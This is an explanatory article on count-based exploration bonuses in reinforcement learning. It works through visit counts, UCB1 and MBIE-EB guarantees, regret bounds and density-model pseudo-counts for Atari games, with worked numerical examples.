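# Count-based exploration bonuses in reinforcement learning: visit counts, density-model pseudo-counts and state hashing

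## Exploration, visit counts and the idea of a bonus

Count-based exploration is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The agent counts how often it has been in each situation, and its algorithm adds an extra reward, the exploration bonus, whenever it enters one it has rarely met. The bonus is meant to lead the agent to parts of the problem it would otherwise never see. The method has strong guarantees in small problems. In large ones, such as video games where the agent sees only the screen, exactly the same situation almost never occurs twice, so researchers replace the count with an estimate.

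### The decision problem

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a). "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, so a reward of 1 that arrives t steps from now has a present value of γᵗ.

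A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness in it. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the same expectation with the first action fixed at a. (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, set out these definitions in full.) For the best possible policy, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

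Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

The Q-value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards, averaged over the states it might lead to. An agent with the correct Q-values can act optimally by picking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

The agent does not know the correct Q-values at first, so Q-learning, a standard algorithm, starts from arbitrary guesses and corrects them one step at a time. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and moves to s′, the algorithm shifts Q(s, a) a little way towards r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′). This target is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with one observed outcome in place of the average.

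In the tabular setting, the problem is small enough for the agent to store its value estimates in a table with one entry per state-action pair, and each update changes only one entry. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that Atari games are far too big for this. Agents for such games usually rely on function approximation, in which a parametric model, often a neural network, computes Q(s, a) from a description of the state. Experience in one state then carries over to similar states, but an update meant for one state also changes the estimates for others, even when it shouldn't. Visit counts can likewise be stored in a table or estimated with a model.

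### A corridor of 20 cells

The agent's actions determine what data it gets. If it always takes the action with the highest estimated value (Q-value), it may never discover that another action, which looks poor only for lack of data, is better. The most common remedy is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a uniformly random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest Q-value. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) attributes the method's popularity to three properties: it is simple, it works the same way regardless of how learning is going, and it gives every possible sequence of actions some probability, however small.

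Tiny probabilities are a problem when reward is sparse, meaning that almost every step yields a reward of zero. Suppose an agent is in a corridor of 20 cells, each with two actions. One action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start, and the agent cannot tell in advance which is which. The only reward, 1, comes from the correct action in the last cell. This is essentially the "Blind Cliffwalk" of *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015). An agent that picks the two actions with equal probability succeeds on a given attempt with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Attempts last two steps on average, so the expected wait for the first reward is about 2.1 million steps, and each extra cell doubles that wait.

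ε-greedy does nothing for this agent. Until the first reward arrives all the Q-values are equal, so the "greedy" choice is itself a coin toss. And if the estimates happen to lean towards the wrong action, things get much worse: with ε = 0.1, the correct action has probability 0.05 per cell, and the chance of 20 in a row is about 10⁻²⁶. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, ran a standard learning algorithm on corridors of different lengths and found the exponential growth in practice as well. (Their own way out was to start the agent near the end of the corridor and move the starting point back bit by bit, which requires a demonstration of the solution.)

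### Paying for unfamiliar moves

Now suppose the agent records N(s, a), the number of times it has taken action a in cell s, and remembers where its earlier moves led. It receives a bonus of 1 for a move it has never tried and 0 for any other.

On the first attempt, both moves in the first cell are new, so the agent picks one at random. If that move sends it back to the start, the move loses its bonus and the agent takes the other one. In the second cell, both moves are new again. Whenever the agent is sent back, it retraces the moves it knows to work and heads for the nearest untried one. Each failed attempt therefore rules out one of the 20 wrong moves, so the agent reaches the end by its 21st attempt at the latest, in at most 420 steps, compared with about two million for the random agent. Until it reaches the end, only the bonus guides it, because every outcome it has seen has a task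 reward of zero.

In general, the agent maximises a total reward, r(s, a) + β b(s, a). The task reward r, which many papers call extrinsic, comes from the environment and is what the designer wants maximised. The agent's own algorithm produces the exploration bonus b, and the bonus coefficient β sets its size relative to the task reward. In the corridor, a few wrong moves may still be untried when the agent first reaches the end. If β is small, the agent ignores them and collects the task reward again, but if β is large, it goes back and tries them.

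The bonus goes into the Bellman equation along with the reward:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β b(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Because of this placement, a bonus available ten cells away raises the Q-values of all the moves that lead there, discounted by distance, so the agent will cross familiar ground to reach unfamiliar ground. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows what goes wrong without such a mechanism, using a grid of N by N cells in which the agent moves down one row per step and must also move right every time to reach a chest in the far corner. The chest holds either treasure or a bomb, and each move to the right carries a small penalty. A random agent reaches the chest with probability (1/2)ᴺ per episode, so for N = 50 it needs about 10¹⁵ episodes. An agent that values information but looks only one step ahead for it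 does no better. Once it knows what the two actions do in the first cell, moving right brings a penalty and no immediate information, so it stops moving right. An optimistic agent, which values each action at the highest value still compatible with the data, assumes the chest holds treasure until it learns otherwise and solves the problem within N episodes. A bonus produces this kind of optimism with little computation, by raising the value of whatever the agent has little data on.

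The bonus is a proxy for the agent's remaining uncertainty about the rewards and where its actions lead, and rare states are worth seeking out only because visiting them reduces that uncertainty. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) explain that counts can serve this purpose in the tabular case because confidence intervals for both quantities shrink in proportion to 1/√N(s, a). The bonus b usually takes the same form.

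Still, a visit count is an imperfect measure of how much an agent has left to learn about a state. One visit is enough for a door that always opens, but a slot machine that pays out one time in a thousand needs thousands. After ten visits to each, the count-based bonus is the same for both. The count also doesn't reflect whether a state could matter to the task, so a dead end and the last cell of the corridor earn equal bonuses for equal counts.

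### Atari games and Montezuma's Revenge

Many experiments with bonuses in large problems use Atari games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the software that lets an agent play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The agent receives the screen, 160 by 210 pixels in 128 colours, and chooses among 18 joystick actions. The reward is typically the change in the score. The console generates 60 frames per second, but agents usually hold each action for four or five frames. Training commonly lasts 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play at normal speed. DQN (Deep Q-Networks), the 2015 algorithm that first reached human-level play in a large fraction of the games, estimates Q-values with a neural network. It keeps only the sign of each reward, so a one-point reward in one game counts as much as a thousand-point reward in another.

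Scores on the platform are hard to compare across papers because some use deterministic games and others add randomness. The original version was fully deterministic, so an agent could do well by memorising a long sequence of actions. Machado and colleagues therefore introduced "sticky actions", under which the environment sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one. Salimans and Chen's agent, trained from a demonstration, scored 74,500 points in Montezuma's Revenge, but its average fell to 10,000 when they made actions stick with probability 0.25 per frame.

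Exploration researchers return to Montezuma's Revenge more than any other game. The player moves a figure through rooms full of traps to collect keys and other items. The first level has 24 rooms. To get the first reward, a key in the first room, the figure has to go down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. This takes about 70 decisions, according to Lintunen and Machado (2026) in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*. According to Salimans and Chen, uniformly random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

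That is roughly the rate for a corridor of 18 cells, and much higher than 70 decisions with 18 actions each would suggest, presumably because many different action sequences reach the key. If a step is one decision of four frames, a random player would pick up the key around a hundred times within the standard budget of 50 million decisions. That is very little reward to learn from, and the player still has much to do after reaching the key. An ε-greedy agent also doesn't behave like a random player. In an open grid, Dabney and colleagues found that with ε at 0.5 or below, the agent hardly ever left a narrow band around its greedy path. In 2016 most published agents still averaged close to zero on Montezuma's Revenge and never saw most of the 24 rooms.

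Ordinary learning agents still have not solved the hard Atari games. In October 2026, Lintunen and Machado tested four agents on ten games known for difficult exploration or long delays between action and reward, with sticky actions and 200 million frames. All four struggled, and none achieved a positive score in Pitfall!. Their own agent, which did best of the four on Montezuma's Revenge, explores by learning extended behaviours such as "go right and down the ladder" and does not use visit counts.

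### When every state is new

The corridor's method, with one count per screen, fails on Atari because the agent can visit only a tiny share of the possible states, and small differences keep it from visiting the same one again. The console has 1,024 bits of memory, so a game could in principle be in any of 2¹⁰²⁴ states, but an agent that plays for 200 million frames sees fewer than 2²⁸ of them. In Freeway, a game about getting a chicken across a busy road, the cars stand in different places at each crossing, so even the tenth crossing has a count of zero, though a player would find it familiar.

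Some screens repeat, mainly near the start of an episode, because every game begins in the same way. After that, nearly every count is zero or one, so the bonus is about the same wherever the agent goes and gives it no reason to prefer one direction to another. Bellemare and colleagues concluded in their 2016 paper on counts that the agent needs a quantity that generalises across states.

The methods that followed all let similar screens share a count. Some derive a pseudo-count from a density model, which assigns probabilities to screens, or from a neural network. Others count hash codes, which are short labels that many screens share. Both approaches depend on a notion of similarity between screens, and Osband and colleagues caution that such bonuses perform well only when that notion fits the task.

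## Why one over the square root of the count works in small problems

The usual bonus, 1/√N(s, a), shrinks at the same rate as the error of an average as observations accumulate. This is easiest to see in a bandit problem, which has only one state. The agent faces several slot machines, called arms, and pulls one at each step. Each arm pays a random reward between 0 and 1 from its own fixed distribution. The agent's regret is the expected reward it loses compared with always pulling the arm with the highest mean.

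### Confidence widths and UCB1

Suppose an arm's true mean is μ and its first n payoffs have an average of x̄. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that this average is too low by a or more:

P(x̄ ≤ μ − a) ≤ exp(−2na²)

The same limit applies to averages that are too high, and it holds for any distribution of payoffs between 0 and 1. To find a width that the error exceeds with probability at most δ, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for a:

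a = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The exponent depends on n and a only through na², so halving the width takes four times as many pulls. Lowering the error probability δ increases the width only slowly, because δ appears inside a logarithm. Going from 1% to one in a million makes the width only 1.7 times as large.

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, turned this width into an algorithm called UCB1 (UCB stands for upper confidence bound). They set δ to t⁻⁴, where t is the total number of pulls so far, which gives a width of √(2 ln t / n). UCB1 pulls every arm once and from then on pulls the arm with the highest index:

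index = x̄ + √(2 ln t / n)

Suppose t = 1000 and there are two arms. The first has an average of 0.50 after 900 pulls, so its width is 0.12 and its index is about 0.62. The second has an average of 0.45 after 100 pulls, so its width is 0.37 and its index is about 0.82. UCB1 pulls the second arm despite its lower average, because after only 100 pulls there is still a good chance that it is the better one. If its average stayed at 0.45, UCB1 would pull it about 360 more times before going back to the first arm. It would also return to the second arm later, since ln t keeps growing, which slowly widens the interval of any arm it isn't pulling.

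When UCB1 pulls an inferior arm, at least one of three conditions must hold: the best arm's average is too low by more than its width, the inferior arm's average is too high by more than its width, or the inferior arm's width is more than half the gap Δ between the two means. The first two are very rare by Hoeffding's inequality, and the third no longer holds once the arm has been pulled 8 ln t / Δ² times. Auer and colleagues conclude that after t total pulls, the expected number of pulls of an inferior arm is at most 8 ln t / Δ² plus a constant of about 4.3. Regret therefore grows only logarithmically with t, and earlier work had shown that no algorithm can make it grow more slowly.

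With a gap of 0.05, the bound allows 44,000 pulls of the worse arm out of a million, only slightly fewer than the roughly 50,000 that ε-greedy would make with ε = 0.1. After a billion pulls, the bound has risen only to 66,000, while the ε-greedy agent has pulled the worse arm 50 million times.

The bound is loose at practical sample sizes. In the same paper's experiments, a variant of UCB1 that narrows the width when an arm's payoffs vary little did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all cases, but Auer and colleagues couldn't prove a regret bound for it. A randomised method with a shrinking ε usually did best, provided they tuned it to the problem.

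### From arms to states: MBIE-EB

In a Markov decision process, the value of an action includes the value of the states it leads to, so the agent has to estimate that too. Exploration bonuses for this setting date back at least to Dyna-Q+ (1990). *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that Dyna-Q+ based its bonuses on how recently the agent had visited a state. The standard count-based version is MBIE-EB (model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus), which Strehl and Littman (2008) introduced in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*.

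The agent records three things for each state-action pair: the visit count N(s, a), the average reward r̂(s, a), and the fraction P̂(s′ | s, a) of visits that led to each next state s′. It then solves

Q̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P̂(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q̃(s′, a′) + β/√N(s, a)

and takes the action with the highest Q̃. This is the Bellman equation with estimates in place of the true rewards and probabilities, plus the bonus. A pair that the agent has never tried gets the value 1/(1 − γ), the most that any policy could earn when rewards lie between 0 and 1. After m visits to a pair, the agent ignores further data from it, and N(s, a) stays at m.

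The bonus coefficient is

β = (1/(1 − γ)) √(ln(2|S||A|m/δ) / 2)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. Unlike the √(2 ln t) in UCB1, β does not grow with time. The limit m makes this possible. With unlimited data, random fluctuations would sooner or later exceed β/√N for any fixed β, but a single constant can cover the first m visits.

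With γ = 0.9, 10 states, 2 actions, δ = 0.05 and, for illustration, m = 1000, the logarithm is 13.6 and β is about 26. No policy in this problem can have a value above 10, so the bonus for a pair with one visit is more than twice the highest possible value. The bonus falls to 2.6 after 100 visits and 0.8 after 1000. Even 0.8 is large, because an agent that collected it at every step would overestimate its discounted return by about 8.

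### The proof, step by step

Strehl and Littman show that MBIE-EB is PAC-MDP (probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes). With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of steps on which the agent is more than ε worse than optimal is bounded by a polynomial in |S|, |A|, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). The definition also requires the computing time per step to be polynomial. The bad steps can come at any time, such as when an agent that has been nearly optimal for a long time reaches an unfamiliar region and has to start learning again.

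The proof begins by establishing optimism, which here means that Q̃ is never below the optimal Q-value, Q*. For the i-th visit to a pair (s, a), define

Xᵢ = rᵢ + γ V*(sᵢ)

where rᵢ is the reward, sᵢ is the state that followed, and V*(sᵢ) is the optimal value of that state. The agent doesn't know V*, but the proof can still refer to it. By the Bellman equation, the mean of Xᵢ is Q*(s, a). Each Xᵢ also lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). The pair thus behaves like a slot machine with mean Q*(s, a), and Hoeffding's inequality applies again. After k visits, the probability that the average of the Xᵢ is below Q*(s, a) by β/√k or more is at most

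exp(−2β²(1 − γ)²)

The count k cancels out, so a bonus of β/√k gives the same protection after one visit as after a thousand. This is the mathematical reason for the square root. With the value of β above, the probability equals δ/(2|S||A|m). There are |S||A| pairs with up to m counts each, so the probability that any of these averages falls that far short is at most δ/2.

The Xᵢ use V*, but the agent's calculation uses its estimated values. Strehl and Littman handle this difference by induction. The agent solves its equation by value iteration. It starts with every Q̃ at 1/(1 − γ), then repeatedly computes the right-hand side and uses the results as the new Q̃ values. The starting values are at least Q*. If the values are still at least Q* after some round, then in the next round the agent averages next-state values that are at least V* and adds a bonus that covers the sampling error, so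 the new values are also at least Q*.

Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent observations, but an agent's observations may not be independent. Suppose that state 1 always leads to state 2, and that state 2 leads back to state 1 half the time and otherwise to state 3, from which there is no return. An agent that has visited state 2 m times must have come back from it at least m − 1 times, so its estimate of the probability of coming back is at least (m − 1)/m, even though the true probability is 1/2. This does no harm, because the agent is also very unlikely to make m visits. Strehl and Littman prove in general that any particular sequence of m outcomes is at most as probable for the agent as it would be with independent draws, so an upper limit on the chance of misleading data from independent draws also applies to the agent's data.

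The proof divides state-action pairs into known pairs, which have m visits, and unknown pairs. For known pairs, the estimated rewards and transition probabilities need to be accurate enough for planning. An error of size τ in each transition estimate can shift a policy's value by roughly τ/(1 − γ)², so τ has to be of order ε(1 − γ)². This accuracy takes about 1/τ² observations by Hoeffding's inequality, and estimating a whole distribution over next states multiplies that number by |S|. So m must be of order |S|/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴), up to logarithmic factors.

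The bonuses that remain on known pairs must also be small, so the proof requires β/(√m(1 − γ)) to be at most ε/4. In the example with 10 states, if ε is 1, a tenth of the highest possible value, this requirement alone makes m about 1.7 million visits per pair (with β rising to 32), far more than the 1000 in the illustration.

The last step is to consider the next H time steps from any given moment, where H is 1/(1 − γ) times a logarithmic factor, long enough that later rewards hardly matter. The agent may or may not be likely to "escape" within that time, which means taking an action whose state-action pair is still unknown.

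If the probability of escape is below ε(1 − γ)/4, the agent's real performance is within ε of the optimum. Its plan has a value of at least V* in its optimistic model, but can do worse in reality for four reasons: the chance of escape, the rewards after step H, the errors in the estimates for known pairs, and the leftover bonuses. Each lowers the value by at most ε/4.

If the probability of escape is higher, the agent may perform badly, but it has a good chance of learning something. Each escape adds a visit to an unknown pair, and only m|S||A| such visits are possible before every pair is known. The number of steps with a high probability of escape is therefore at most of order m|S||A|H/(ε(1 − γ)), again up to a logarithm. Substituting for m and H gives the final bound on the number of bad steps:

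|S|²|A| / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶), up to logarithmic factors

These are the only two possibilities because the agent's estimates are optimistic. An agent with pessimistic estimates could stay among the known state-action pairs forever and miss a better policy elsewhere.

### From the theorem to practice

In the example, which has 20 state-action pairs, the bound comes to 200 million steps before constants and logarithms. A worst-case bound like this is a poor prediction of how long learning will take, but it shows that the number of steps needed grows polynomially, whereas random exploration in the corridor needs exponentially many.

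The bound also does not single out 1/√N. R-Max, an older algorithm, assigns every state-action pair the maximum value until it has m visits and then relies entirely on the data, and its bound is of the same order, though slightly better. With a graded bonus, the agent can drop a clearly bad action after a few tries, whereas R-Max has to complete all m. Strehl and Littman saw this difference in SixArms, a problem with six slot machines in which the arms that pay off less often lead to rooms with larger rewards. Over 5,000 steps, MBIE-EB came close to optimal behaviour. R-Max settled on a bad policy too early when m was small, and wasted many pulls on obviously inferior arms when m was large.

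But Strehl and Littman did not use the theorem's β for MBIE-EB in these experiments. They tried a range of settings and reported the best. In RiverSwim, a chain of six states where the agent must swim against a current to reach a large reward, the best coefficient was 0.4 times the maximum reward. With their discount factor of 0.95 and the same illustrative m and δ as before, the theorem's formula gives about 51 times the maximum reward, which is more than a hundred times as much. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) criticises this as a common pattern, arguing that PAC-MDP algorithms explore too much to be useful unmodified and that researchers who report experiments tune the parameters until the guarantee no longer applies.

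### Why a faster-falling bonus can fail

Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, analysed a bonus that shrinks much faster, β/(1 + n). They compared its performance with that of a Bayesian agent, which starts with a prior belief about the transition probabilities and updates it with each observation. The Bayes-optimal policy earns the highest expected reward over the next H steps under this belief, accounting for what the agent will learn along the way. Computing this policy is usually intractable because the planner must treat every possible future belief as a separate state.

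BEB (Bayesian exploration bonus) plans as if its belief will never change, and adds a bonus to make up for the learning that such a plan leaves out. The bonus can shrink at the rate 1/n, where n includes any observations built into the prior, because after n observations one more changes the predicted next-state probabilities by at most 2/(1 + n) in total. With β = 2H², the bonus is at least as large as anything the Bayesian agent could gain from further learning. BEB then stays within ε of the Bayes-optimal policy on all but about |S||A|H⁶/ε² steps, compared with |S|²|A|H⁶/ε³ for standard PAC-MDP bounds.

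A 1/√n bonus reflects how wrong the current estimate could be, while a 1/n bonus reflects how far the next observation could move it. After bad luck with a good action, an agent can have a badly wrong estimate that barely moves with each new observation. The agent may be right to give up on the action by the Bayesian standard, because it doesn't expect to recover the reward lost to more tests within a limited horizon, but giving up for good is a failure under the PAC-MDP definition.

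Kolter and Ng prove that no algorithm can be PAC-MDP if its bonus is at most β/nᵖ for a constant β and some p greater than 1/2. Their counterexample is a bandit with two arms. The first arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. The second gives a fixed reward slightly below 3/4, which the agent already knows, so it carries no bonus. After n pulls of the first arm, its average reward has a typical error of about 0.43/√n. For any β, β/nᵖ eventually becomes smaller than this error, and from then on ordinary bad luck can outweigh the bonus.

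For example, suppose β = 1, p = 1, and the second arm always pays 0.70. With probability about 16%, the first arm pays out at most 14 times in its first 22 pulls. Its average plus its bonus is then at most 14/22 + 1/22, or 0.68, so the agent has switched to the second arm by then at the latest. It never switches back, because the first arm's average and bonus change only when the agent pulls that arm, and so it loses 0.05 per pull forever. With a bonus of 1/√n, the first arm's index after 14 payouts in 22 pulls would be 0.85, and the agent would keep testing it.

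A bonus of β/√n can also fail in this way, but a suitable β limits the probability of failure to any δ the designer chooses. For bonuses that shrink faster than 1/√n, the probability of failure in Kolter and Ng's construction stays above 0.15 whatever the constant is.

The loss in the counterexample is small and shrinks as β grows. Kolter and Ng call the setting fairly extreme. They also ran both algorithms on a chain of five states where the agent's action has the opposite effect 20% of the time. BEB earned more than MBIE-EB when both used their best coefficient, 2.5. BEB did much worse with the theoretical value of 2H², which is 72 here.

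*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* treats the theorem as proof that the inverse square root is optimal. That is somewhat too strong, because the theorem requires β to be a constant that doesn't depend on the required accuracy ε. Multiplying MBIE-EB's β by √m and using a 1/n bonus gives a bonus at least as large as the original at every count up to m, and equal to it at m. The MBIE-EB proof should then work much as before, though the agent would explore even more at low counts. The counterexample does rule out choosing one coefficient for a 1/n bonus and relying on it at every level of accuracy.

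### Sharper bounds: UCBVI and optimistic Q-learning

Later analyses often bound regret, which also accounts for how bad the bad steps are. They typically divide time into episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. An optimistic agent's estimate of its own policy's value is at least the optimal value, so its loss in an episode is at most the amount by which it overestimates that policy. The overestimate comes from the bonuses along the way and from sampling errors, which are smaller than the bonuses, so total regret is at most about twice the sum of all the bonuses the agent has collected.

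In this sum, a pair with k visits contributes 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√k, which is at most 2√k. Over T steps, the sum is largest when the visits are spread evenly over the |S||A| pairs, and it is then about 2√(|S||A|T). This bound holds however the agent chooses its actions. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a version of this calculation for episodes. Because the sum grows only as √T, the average loss per step goes to zero.

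*Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), which is similar to MBIE-EB but designed for episodic problems. The agent adds a bonus to each reward, then computes values backwards from the last step of the episode. The simple version derives the bonus from Hoeffding's inequality. Future value can range from 0 to H, so the bonus is about H/√N times a logarithmic factor, and the regret is of order √(H²|S||A|T). *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (2019) explains that this is √H times the minimax rate, the best regret that any algorithm can guarantee on the hardest problems.

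A better bonus removes the extra factor by using Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for variance as well as range. The bonus is roughly √(Var · L/N) + cHL/N, where Var is the variance of the next state's value, L is a logarithmic term and c is a constant. This variance can be of order H² at any single step, but not at every step of an episode, because the total reward never exceeds H. The UCBVI proof shows that it averages about H per step, which reduces the regret by a factor of √H. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) confirms that the upper and lower bounds then match up to logarithmic factors.

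A bonus based only on the count is the same for a door that always opens and a slot machine that rarely pays out, if both have been tried equally often. The Bernstein bonus also depends on the variance of the outcomes, so it falls as 1/N for the door, where the variance is zero, and as 1/√N for the slot machine. This doesn't conflict with Kolter and Ng's result, because the faster decay applies only where outcomes don't vary.

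*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (He, Zhou and Gu, 2020) studies discounted problems without episodes. It uses a Bernstein bonus to obtain a regret of order √(|S||A|T)/(1 − γ)^1.5 and gives a lower bound that matches this up to logarithmic factors.

All these algorithms build a model of transitions and plan with it. Jin and colleagues showed in 2018 that Q-learning, which uses no model, can also explore efficiently with a bonus. *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this algorithm, which starts every Q-value at H, the highest possible return, and includes a bonus proportional to H^1.5/√N in the target of each update.

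The step size after t earlier visits is (H + 1)/(H + t + 1). With H = 10 and t = 100, this is about 0.1, ten times as large as the step size of an ordinary average. Recent visits get more weight because older updates used less accurate next-state values. But the estimate effectively uses only about 1/H of the data, so the bonus contains H^1.5 where UCBVI's has H. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that refinements make the regret minimax-optimal in the long run, but that no known model-free method achieves this at every sample size.

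### Tabular work in 2025 and 2026

Theorists are still improving the tabular algorithms, and some now change how the bonus enters the reward. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, object to adding a bonus to a reward estimate that may itself be unreliable. Their agent uses a weighted average:

reward = (1 − p) r̂(s, a) + p E(s, a)

E measures the agent's uncertainty and is proportional to 1/√N in the main analysis, where N is the visit count. The weight on uncertainty, p, is E divided by its maximum. If that maximum is the value after one visit, then p = 1/√N. At first the agent seeks only uncertainty and ignores the estimated reward. After 100 visits, p is 0.1, so the estimated reward has 90% of the weight.

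The exploration term p E falls as 1/N, a rate that Kolter and Ng's theorem seems to rule out. The probable explanation is that the scaling factor in Ma and Lee's sample-complexity theorem contains √m, where m is a threshold on the visit count. The coefficient therefore depends on the required accuracy.

The theorem limits the number of bad steps to |S||A|/(ε²(1 − γ)³) + |S|²|A|/(ε(1 − γ)²), up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this comes to 40,000 in the example with 10 states and 2 actions, compared with 200 million for MBIE-EB and a lower bound of 20,000 for any algorithm. So the 2008 bound for MBIE-EB was large mostly because of the analysis and a crude bonus. Ma and Lee believe theirs is the first algorithm to come this close to the lower bound while learning purely from its own experience. *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) had already reported upper and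 lower bounds that match up to logarithms, so their claim presumably depends on the two results making different assumptions about transitions.

Another approach uses older data to shrink the coefficient. In *Learning Upper–Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL*, Reboul and Halconruy (2025) first compute upper and lower limits on the optimal values from a fixed dataset. They then run a variant of UCBVI whose bonus depends on the distance between these limits instead of the full range from 0 to H, so the agent has little reason to explore states whose values the old data already determine precisely. They report much lower regret than UCBVI on small test problems. The guarantee assumes that the dataset covers every reachable part of the problem, and an agent facing a hard exploration problem lacks such data.

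An agent can be optimistic without a bonus. *Quantile of Means* (2026) describes an agent that keeps many estimates of each value and acts on one of the higher ones. It needs at least 26 ln(5|S|HK/δ) estimates, where |S| is the number of states, H is the number of steps per episode and K is the number of episodes. For 10 states, 10-step episodes, 1000 episodes and δ = 0.05, this is about 420.

### What the proof needs

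The guarantee for MBIE-EB rests on five conditions, which are hard to satisfy with function approximation except in special cases such as linear models:

1. The agent has an exact, separate count for each state-action pair. The width β/√k is only valid if k is the number of observations of that particular pair. If visits to other pairs inflate the count, the bonus is too small and optimism can fail.

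2. Each pair yields repeated draws from one fixed distribution. The rewards and transition probabilities must not change over time, and the state must include everything that affects what happens next. The proof also relies on V* being fixed, since the agent's own value estimates change as it learns.

3. β is large enough for the bonus to cover the sampling error of every pair at every count up to m. The tuned coefficients in the experiments don't meet this condition.

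4. The agent replans exactly after each new observation, so that the high value of an untried pair immediately raises the values of all the states that lead to it. Strehl and Littman's proof tolerates a small planning error. Optimistic Q-learning does without replanning, but it needs a table in which every entry starts at the maximum and changes only when the agent visits that pair.

5. There are finitely many pairs. Their number limits both the chance that some estimate is badly wrong and the total number of visits to unknown pairs. To get any benefit from the guarantee, the agent must also have time to visit the relevant pairs often enough to learn about them.

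## Pseudo-counts derived from a density model

Exact counts are of little use on Atari. Bellemare and colleagues (2016) therefore kept the form of the MBIE-EB bonus but replaced the visit count with a pseudo-count inferred from a density model that generalises across screens.

### From probabilities to counts

A density model learns from the states the agent has seen so far and assigns a probability to any state. It ignores the order of the states, so it estimates how common a state is rather than which state will come next. The simplest density model is a table of frequencies, where a state seen 3 times in 100 steps has probability 0.03. More useful models give similar states similar probabilities, so a state can have a substantial probability before the agent first sees it.

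A probability alone doesn't determine a count, since 0.02 could come from 2 visits in 100 steps or from 200 visits in 10,000. One more visit raises the frequency to 0.0297 in the first case but only to 0.0201 in the second, and the pseudo-count uses this difference to tell the two cases apart.

Let ρ be the probability that the model currently gives to a state x. The recoding probability, ρ′, is the probability it would give to x after training on x once more. (The name comes from data compression, where the probability of a symbol determines the length of its code.) Bellemare and colleagues treat both probabilities as if they were ratios of counts, with the extra observation adding exactly one visit:

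ρ = N̂ / n̂  and  ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

N̂ is the pseudo-count of x, and n̂ is the pseudo-count total, which plays the part of the total number of observations. The first equation gives n̂ = N̂/ρ. Substituting this into the second and solving for N̂ gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

For example, if ρ = 0.02 and ρ′ = 0.03, then N̂ = 0.02 × 0.97 / 0.01 = 1.94 and n̂ = 97. If the extra observation had raised the probability only to 0.021, the pseudo-count would be about 19.6.

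When ρ′ is small, as it is for any single Atari screen, the pseudo-count is approximately ρ/(ρ′ − ρ), which is one divided by the proportional rise in the state's probability after one more observation. A pseudo-count of 100 therefore means that seeing the screen once more would raise its probability by about 1% of its current value.

The formula requires a learning-positive model, which never assigns a state a lower probability after training on that state. If the probability fell, the pseudo-count would be negative. If it stayed the same, the pseudo-count would be infinite and the bonus zero. A state with probability zero has a pseudo-count of zero, provided training makes its probability positive but less than 1.

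With a plain frequency table, the formula returns the true count exactly. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, work out a slightly different case, an environment whose observations have four possible labels. Their model adds one to each label's count. After t observations, a label that has appeared N times has

ρ = (N + 1) / (t + 4)  and  ρ′ = (N + 2) / (t + 5)

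These already have the form of the two defining equations, with N̂ = N + 1 and n̂ = t + 4, so the pseudo-count is the true count plus one. A label that has never appeared has a pseudo-count of 1, and its bonus is 1 instead of infinite.

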